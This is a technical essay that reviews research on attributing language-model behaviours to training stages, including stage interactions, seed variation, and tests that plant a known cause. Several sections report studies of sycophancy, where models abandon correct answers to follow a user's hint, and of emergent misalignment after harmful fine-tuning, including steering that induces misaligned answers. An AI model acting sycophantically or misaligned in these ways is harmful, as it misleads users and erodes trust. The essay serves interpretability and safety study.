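*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* describes a training stage that clearly improves a model but has almost no effect on the end result. In *on-policy distillation* (OPD), a student model writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each token towards a stronger teacher model's probability for that token.

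The student had 4 billion weights and the teacher 14 billion. The untrained student averaged about 19% across six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, and the teacher averaged about 42%. Distillation alone raised the student's score to 29.2%. Training the student with RLVR first raised its score to 38.5%, but distillation from the same teacher then lowered it to 28.4%.

Accuracy rose by about 20 points from the checkpoint before RLVR to the one after it. But comparing the final model with one distilled without RLVR shows that RLVR's effect on final accuracy was roughly zero or slightly negative. A table of scores after each stage would show a large gain after RLVR and a large loss after distillation, even though distillation improved the same student by 10 points when RLVR had not come first.

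Distillation moved the RLVR student's probabilities steadily closer to the teacher's, as intended, but the student's accuracy fell. A brief SFT stage on the teacher's correct answers prepared the student for distillation better than RLVR did, even though SFT itself improved the student much less. It raised the score that distillation reached from 33.6% to 35.4% and prevented the decline that otherwise followed the peak. The benefit levelled off after about 75 to 150 steps of SFT.

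The starting point also mattered when RLVR came last. Students prepared by distillation reached higher accuracy under RLVR than students prepared by SFT, although both started RLVR with comparable scores. The gap widened as RLVR continued. A developer who credited the whole final gain to RLVR would overlook how much the earlier stage had contributed.

### Bringing existing mechanisms into use

In these experiments, an earlier training stage changes what the model learns in a later one. A later stage can also make a behaviour appear by activating a mechanism the model already has, even if the model learns very little specific to that behaviour during the stage.

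In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) investigated why models abandon correct answers when a prompt hints at a wrong one. The hints in their multiple-choice tests included a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer from the model and an irrelevant fact about the wrong option. They looked for the cause in *attention heads*, the units that copy information from one position in a text to another.

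In three models, replacing the outputs of the eight heads with the largest effect with their outputs from the same question without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. Doing the same with eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In a fourth, larger model, the effect was spread over more heads. The heads also played only a modest part in sycophancy when models answered freely, so these results mainly concern multiple-choice questions.

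The team then copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into the aligned model. This is a very small removal experiment, because it undoes everything post-training did to those weights. The aligned model still followed hints almost as often as before. Post-training's changes to the copied weights therefore don't account for the behaviour, though the heads still received inputs from the rest of the aligned model that differed from those in the base model.

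#### An onset that depends on the format

Base models appear not to abandon correct answers in response to hints when tested in the chat format that aligned models use. But four of the six base models hardly ever answered correctly in that format, so they had almost no correct answers to abandon. In plain text, base models often gave in to hints. When base and post-trained models were compared in plain text on the same questions, post-training significantly reduced this behaviour in four of six model families.

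A study that looked for the behaviour's onset in chat format would therefore place it in post-training, while one that used plain text would place it in pretraining, and each would be correct for the format it tested.

SFT made the behaviour appear in chat format, but this didn't require training data about hints or agreement. After Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, it gave in to hints in chat format at least as often as the full Tülu 3 SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 code examples had about the same effect. Without any fine-tuning, the base model also gave in more often when eight ordinary chat turns came before the question. Its rate rose from 22% to 69% on questions chosen because an aligned model gave in to them.

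The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the existing tendency. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a hint raised the probability of the wrong answer more after this stage than after DPO. To find out how, the team took two models and swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the two checkpoints of each. For suggested answers, this moved the hint's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In one of the models, some random sets of layers initially did as well, but the team then noticed that these sets contained an important attention head from the same mechanism. New random sets without that head moved the effect by less than 30%.

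### A persona subspace

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) makes a similar argument about emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. Nadaf took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model that had not had such training and ran it on identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. For each of four domains, the differences in the model's activations gave a four-dimensional subspace. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones.

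Nadaf then trained the model on harmful advice in several ways. Removing the subspace from the model's activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. In the model without this training, adding the persona direction to the activations produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But applying the same projection to the weight gradients, so that no update could move along the subspace, barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it.

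Different weight changes can produce the same activation, which may explain this contrast. Suppose an activation is a + b, both weights start at 0, and training raises the activation to 1. If we block every change to a, training can raise b to 1 instead. To prevent this, we have to hold the activation itself at 0. In such a case, keeping a weight update out of a subspace leaves the behaviour unchanged, even though the behaviour depends entirely on the activations in that subspace.

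One reason for caution about the prevention result is that removing the subspace also abolished the narrow behaviour that the training data taught, so it may have blocked this kind of learning in general. Another is that the experiments used only one model. The subspace also came from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, so the experiments show that the structure existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not whether pretraining or an earlier post-training stage formed it.

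Nadaf also found that the first update on insecure code shifted the model's preferences towards misaligned answers more than the first update on the same code presented as teaching material. But ordinary chat data shifted them slightly more than the insecure code did, so a shift in this direction at the first step is not by itself a sign of harmful data.

### Traits traced through pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looks for such directions much earlier in training, in 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A *persona vector* is the average difference between a model's activations when it writes text that shows a trait and when it writes text that shows the opposite. The paper tests evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

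The team could extract vectors that strengthened a trait after only 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier checkpoints couldn't write coherently enough for the method, so the directions may have formed sooner. The traits did not develop together, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from very early checkpoints still worked on the final Instruct model, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Pretraining kept refining the directions long after they were first usable.

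Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training only adjusts how strongly a model expresses its personas, and that most of the suppression happens during DPO. For sycophancy, this seems to conflict with Blank and colleagues' finding that the same Instruct model gave in to users far more often after DPO. But the first study measures how much an added vector increases flattering or agreeable answers, while the second measures how often the unmodified model abandons a correct answer.

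A usable direction for a behaviour is also weaker evidence that pretraining produced it than an existing tendency to behave that way. A model trained on many stories about villains must distinguish internally between cruel and harmless characters to predict the text. The vector shows that pretraining built this distinction, but a later stage may still determine whether the model behaves like a villain when it answers a user.

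### Evidence that SFT changes the mechanism itself

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about SFT. They studied sycophancy and repetitive text in 23 models from four families. For each behaviour, they selected a small set of internal units that predict it and found the few directions that account for most of the variation in those units' activity. They then tracked these directions through post-training.

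Their model of behaviour allows three kinds of change. If φ is the activity of the selected units and the columns of U are the main directions, the position of an example is z = Uᵀφ. The probability of the behaviour is then approximately

σ(β · (z + τ))

where σ turns any number into a probability, β sets how strongly the position affects the output, and τ sets the threshold. For example, let φ be (2, 4), U the single direction (1, 0), β = 1 and τ = −3. Then z is 2 and the probability is σ(−1), or 27%. Training could raise it to 73% in any of these ways:

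- turn the direction U to (0, 1), which makes z equal to 4
- change the activity φ to (4, 4), which also makes z equal to 4
- move the threshold τ to −1.

Wang and colleagues call a change of direction *rewriting* and the other two kinds of change *reweighting*. They report that SFT substantially moves and turns the directions, while training on rewards largely keeps them and changes how the model uses them. All three kinds of change give exactly the same rate of behaviour, so testing the model's answers alone could not distinguish them.

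This partly contradicts the view that post-training only strengthens or weakens existing mechanisms. It may not contradict the attention-head results, because Wang and colleagues examined units in a different part of the network. A model can keep the heads that pass on a hint and still change how later layers represent the resulting behaviour. SFT also tends to move the weights much further than training on rewards, so some of the rewriting may come from that distance rather than from the objective. Comparing runs that moved the weights equally far would help separate these two causes.

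### Credit for building and for triggering

When one stage builds a mechanism and another activates it, the behaviour needs both, as in the u × g example. Attributing a percentage of the behaviour to each stage is therefore not very informative. Stating what each stage is being compared with is more useful.

For the hint-following heads, how much of the behaviour we attribute to SFT depends heavily on how we change that stage when we rerun the training. Without any SFT, the base model can hardly answer questions in chat format, so by this comparison SFT accounts for nearly all of the behaviour. If we instead replace the SFT data with 200 unrelated assistant examples, the behaviour remains, so the particular data account for very little. A developer who read only the first result might search the SFT data for examples that reward agreement and remove them, which would probably achieve little.

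Subtracting weight differences can't isolate pretraining's contribution to a behaviour. Removing pretraining's weight difference from the final model would leave random initial weights plus the changes from post-training, and that model could not write text. Every behaviour would disappear, so by this measure pretraining would get credit for all of them.

Comparing models that share a base is more informative. Meta's chat model and Tülu 3 started from the same Llama 3.1 base, but Gupta and colleagues found that hints raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's model than in Tülu 3. Pretraining can't explain that gap because it was identical for both. It may have created the mechanism in both models, and the different post-training recipes may have determined how strongly each model used it.

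## Checking an attribution against a known cause and against chance

Two models that went through the same post-training would still differ somewhat, because training involves chance. The random seed sets the order of the examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of the adapter. To judge an attribution, we need to know how large a difference chance alone produces. It also helps to test the method on a behaviour whose cause is known.

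### Variation between repeated runs

*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) measured this variation in Laya, a 421-million-weight model that answers multiple-choice questions. Four copies were trained from the same checkpoint on the same 2,818 examples, with only the seed changed. One copy ended at a distance of 6.34 from the starting weights. Pairs of copies were 6.61 to 6.82 apart, so this copy was closer to its starting point than to any other copy.

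The runs still had something in common. Two weight changes of length 6.34 at right angles would leave the models 9.0 apart, and these models were closer than that. The average cosine between the four weight changes was 0.42. If each change is the sum of a shared part and an independent random part, the shared part makes up about 42% of the squared length. But the cosine with copies trained on other recipes was 0.41, so most of the shared part comes from data and settings that the recipes have in common.

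Khan and colleagues tried to isolate what was specific to a recipe by subtracting the weights of a plain copy from those of a specialist copy, whose training differed in one respect, such as extra examples with rewritten option names. They repeated this with other seeds for two recipes. The resulting vectors had cosines of only 0.04 and 0.02 across seeds, so they estimate that about 3% of such a vector comes from the recipe and the rest is noise. Even 3% may be too high, since vectors from different recipes also had a cosine of 0.02 with each other.

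When Khan and colleagues added the vectors to plain copies with other seeds, the copies still gained on average 61% to 103% of the specialist's skill. They conclude that the skill lies in the few per cent that the runs share. The runs might instead learn the same skill by changing different weights. In the earlier a + b example, one run could raise a and another b.

Other work supports this second reading. Park and Cho repeated the fine-tuning of several image models and found cosines of 0.14 to 0.24 between the weight changes, but 0.93 to 0.97 between the resulting changes in how the models match images to labels. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), a study of models that predict brain activity, LoRA updates from different seeds had a cosine of 0.026 but computed nearly the same function. Because one of LoRA's two matrices starts at random values and changes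 little in training, updates from different seeds can be nearly at right angles whatever they compute.

Subtracting the same reference from two models can also make their weight changes look similar when they are not. When Khan and colleagues subtracted one plain copy from two others, the differences had a cosine of 0.50, because both contained the subtracted copy's random part with the same sign. Subtracting the checkpoint that all the copies started from avoids this.

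Subspace comparisons need the same caution. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the 16 strongest output directions of different updates to a small Qwen model, on a scale from 0 to 1. A DPO update had an overlap of 0.28 with a second run of the same recipe and 0.27 with a run that swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The measure ignores the sign of a change, so it can't distinguish these two runs, even though they had opposite goals. An overlap well above the 0.04 found between an SFT update and random directions therefore doesn't show that two updates were trained towards the same goal.

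### Which stages stand out from the noise

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of a stage with the variation between reruns of that stage, measuring activations instead of weights. For each checkpoint of a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model, they listed the 10,000 strongest links between internal features that tend to be active together. The distance between two checkpoints is the percentage of distinct links across their two lists that appear on only one list.

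| Training | Distance from the base model (%) | Distance between reruns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 5.71–6.15 | 3.44–3.81 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 3.17–3.56 | 3.03–3.34 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 3.38–3.86 | 3.54–3.94 |

Only the SFT distances clearly exceeded the variation between reruns, and they did so again in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The DPO distances were at the edge of the rerun range, and the reinforcement learning distances were within it. The model had still learned something from reinforcement learning, because its accuracy on the training task rose. These runs were also short, so the result is weak evidence about production RLVR.

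A stage can have a consistent effect and still fail this kind of test. Suppose each run changes the weights by a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length 1, and that the shared part and all the random parts are at right angles to one another. Each model is then √2 from the base and √2 from every other model. The shared part makes up half of the squared change in every run, yet the change from the base is no larger than the difference between reruns. Chen and colleagues therefore treat such results as non-detections, not as evidence that a stage did nothing.

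They also show that a few reruns can prove little. Suppose a stage has no effect beyond chance, so that the base model is interchangeable with k reruns. Each of the k + 1 models is then equally likely to be the one that differs most from the rest, and the chance that it is the base is at most 1/(k + 1). With four reruns this is 1 in 5, however large the measured effect. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes 19 reruns. The team later trained 20 SFT runs, and all of them were further from the base than from one another. Tülu 3, which they also examined, has only one checkpoint per stage.

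Differences in hardware can look like an effect of training. In an earlier analysis, DPO seemed to stand out more the longer it ran, with 0, 2 and then 4 of 4 runs falling outside the range for reruns. But the team had analysed the base model on a different type of graphics card from most of the trained models. When they used a single type, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, so the team withdrew the claim.

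### What one pair of checkpoints can support

A model's behaviour can vary between training runs as much as its weights do. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the same fine-tuning of a 1-billion-weight Llama model gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Every run made the model more harmful, so the seed changed the size of the effect but not its direction. Noisy data can make the outcome even less predictable. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), three runs used the same data, with 40% of the labels wrong. One run lost no performance, one lost a moderate amount and one collapsed completely.

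Benchmark error bars measure how much a score depends on which questions the test contains, not how much it varies between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an error of ±3.4 percentage points from the choice of questions on a 1,000-question test, and variation between training runs about twice as large.

The need for repeated training runs depends on the claim. If a model gives in to users more often after DPO than before it, and the evaluation is accurate, then DPO raised the rate in that model, whatever happens in other runs. But the claim that this DPO recipe makes models give in more often is also about runs that nobody has tested, and one pair of checkpoints can't show how consistent the effect is. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of where cognitive biases in language models come from, therefore fine-tunes models on the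 same instruction data with three seeds before comparing causes.

When a behaviour is attributed to an earlier stage, chance affects even a claim about one particular model. Leaving that stage out could have produced many different models, because the later stages could have gone in many ways. The effect of rerunning training without that stage is therefore a range or an average, and one retrained model is one sample from that range.

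### A behaviour with a planted cause

Repeated runs show whether a result is stable, but a method can be consistently wrong. Nautiyal (2026) checks attribution methods against a known cause in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*. For the paper's test suite, BehaviorTrace, Nautiyal trains a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT".

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes, so Nautiyal first taught the association with SFT on ten examples. He then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the answers could earn a bonus if they contained "QZXBT", and the answers that earned it are the planted cause.

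Nautiyal verified this cause by retraining in an earlier, closely matched set-up. Removing the rewarded answers lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points for three seeds, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. But for the first seed, the model still responded with "QZXBT" about 65% of the time because of the SFT examples, so even this deliberately simple behaviour had causes in two stages.

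The attribution methods rank the training answers by how well their gradients match the gradient for producing "QZXBT". Precision is the share of the top-ranked answers that had earned the bonus. As a control, Nautiyal ranked answers by the size of the gradient alone, without any reference to the behaviour:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best targeted method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
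| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The control reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. This is because, in GRPO, if all four answers to a prompt get the same reward, their advantages are zero and they contribute nothing to the update. A bonus for one answer makes the rewards differ, so steps with bonuses tend to have larger gradients, whatever the bonus is for.

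The methods identified the period when the bonus was active, but not the answers that earned it. Among the answers from steps that changed the model in that period, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. All the answers in a step shared one recorded gradient, so the methods could hardly distinguish between them. Using a separate gradient for each answer gave unstable results. For one checkpoint, a score of 0.624 (where 0.5 is chance) fell to 0.526 when Nautiyal sampled new answers from the same model. The behaviour itself also varied across the three seeds, appearing in 100%, 40% and 70% of test responses.

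The problem of size also affects attribution to whole stages. SFT usually changes the weights far more than DPO does, so a method whose score grows with the size of the change would attribute almost any behaviour to SFT. A stage attribution should at least do better than ranking the stages by how much they change the weights. Saved checkpoints already separate the stages, so the difficulty of separating answers within a step does not arise here. But a pipeline has only a few stages, so a method can easily pick the right one by chance.

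### Predictions over longer stretches of training

Attributing a behaviour to an early stage requires predicting how a change at that stage would have affected the rest of training, as the AA-Score is meant to do. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, MAGIC, against actual retraining. MAGIC works backwards through the recorded updates to calculate how the final loss would change if a block of training text were given slightly less weight.

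They trained small models with 86 and 152 million weights from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never occurred in training. To check the predictions, they removed sets of text blocks, retrained the model and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss:

| Model and stretch of training | Correlation with retraining |
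|---|---|
| 152 million weights, four windows of 100 steps | 0.86–0.99 |
| 86 million weights, short windows with large batches | 0.90–0.99 |
| 86 million weights, 400 steps | −0.08 |
| 86 million weights, full run of 30,518 steps | 0.17 and 0.22 |

The predictions were accurate over short windows and close to useless over long ones. Length may not be the only cause, because the windows with more steps also used smaller batches. In the full run, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards also grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.45%, it would grow by a factor of about 3 × 10⁵⁹ over the run, and the largest number a standard 32-bit format can hold is about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 45% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but they still didn't predict what retraining would do.

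The rankings of individual blocks were also specific to one run, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 across different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. Patterns for whole kinds of data were more stable. In every run, the blocks with the strongest effects, good or bad, were mostly worked examples and simple arithmetic facts. This is encouraging for attribution to stages, which are larger still, although Lee and colleagues did not test stages as units.

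One of their experiments shows that attribution within a single stage could miss the effect of an earlier one. They pretrained one model on code and another on web text, both without any arithmetic, and then gave each the same 800 steps of mathematics training. The code model solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the web-text model solved 26. Within the mathematics stage, MAGIC's predictions were almost perfect for both models, with correlations of 0.995 and 0.996. But those predictions cover only the data in that stage, so they can't explain the fivefold difference that came from pretraining.

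The results don't apply directly to subtracting a stage delta, because subtraction doesn't account for how later updates would have changed without that stage. Subtraction can therefore be wrong whether the later stage is short or long.

### A proposed test for a two-stage pipeline

The design proposed below would test stage attribution directly. No study seems to have carried it out in full. *Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it trains all eight combinations of three stages, but it only compares their performance and uses no planted behaviour or weight arithmetic. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also varies the stages under controlled conditions, to find out when reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability.

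In a pipeline that runs SFT and then RLVR, a researcher can create a known cause by adding SFT examples that teach a harmless habit, such as using a made-up word. The researcher then prepares all four combinations: the base model, SFT only, RLVR only, and both. A fifth model goes through both stages, but without the added examples in SFT. Comparing it with the model that had both stages and the added examples shows what those examples caused, even if leaving out SFT altogether would break the model's answer format.

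If θ₀ is the base model, θ₁ the SFT model and θ₂ the final model, subtracting the SFT delta from the final weights gives

θ₂ − (θ₁ − θ₀) = θ₀ + (θ₂ − θ₁)

Subtracting the SFT weight change from the final model leaves the base model plus the change that RLVR made after SFT. A model trained with RLVR only is the base model plus the change that RLVR makes without SFT. Comparing the two models directly tests whether subtracting the SFT change has the same effect as rerunning training without SFT.

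Suppose answers with the made-up word happen to earn slightly higher rewards, so RLVR strengthens the habit. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Answers with the word (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0 |
| SFT only | 50 |
| RLVR only | 0 |
| Both stages | 80 |
| Both stages, without the planted examples | 0 |
| Both stages, SFT delta subtracted | 30 |

The onset correctly points to SFT. The rerun effect of SFT is 80 points, the same as the effect of the planted examples. The removal effects are 50 points for SFT and 30 for RLVR. These also add up to 80, but they understate the effect of SFT. RLVR strengthened a habit it would not have produced without SFT, and subtracting the SFT delta does not remove the part that RLVR added.

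#### Seeds and controls

With four seeds for every trained model, this takes 8 SFT runs and 12 RLVR runs. If each of the four models with the planted examples shows the habit more often than any of the four without them, chance is an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues calculate that two groups of four would separate completely by chance, in either direction, with a probability of at most 1/35. Small models would reduce the compute needed, since one fine-tuning run of Laya takes about five minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

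The subtraction needs its own controls. One is a random weight change of equal size, but Shiromani's leverage measurements suggest that this may be too weak a test. A second random change, scaled up until it alters ordinary outputs as much as the real delta does, would be a harder test. A third control would be to subtract the delta produced by an SFT run without the planted examples. If that also removes the habit, the habit's disappearance is not evidence that the real delta contained it.

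The attribution itself should use a coefficient of 1, but trying values such as 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25 would show whether the result depends on the exact strength. Large coefficients can also make a result depend more on the seed. When Khan and colleagues added four specialist vectors to Laya at full strength, replacing one of them with a vector made by the same recipe from another seed changed the share of skills the model kept from 42% to as much as 66%. At a quarter of that strength, the share stayed between 46% and 55%.

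Researchers should also test every edited model on general knowledge, instruction following and language quality, so that they don't mistake damage to the model for successful removal of the habit. Planting a second, unrelated habit during RLVR would provide another check, because subtracting the SFT delta should leave that habit intact.

All of this concerns one planted habit, but testing whether a method identifies the right stage takes many pipelines. Half should have the habit planted in SFT and half in RLVR, and the person applying the method shouldn't know which is which. Someone who guesses has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more of 20 right. A method that always attributes the habit to the stage with the larger weight change would get 10 right. Some pipelines should have a habit that the base model already shows, so that the right answer is neither stage.

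Planting a habit is harder in RLVR than in SFT, as Nautiyal's ten SFT examples show. One solution is to reward something the base model already does occasionally. A more serious limitation is that a made-up word is easy to recognize in both the training data and the answers. Blank and colleagues traced sycophancy to preference data that contained almost no examples of it. A method could pass this test for planted words and still fail for a behaviour like that, so later versions should plant causes that don't resemble their effects.
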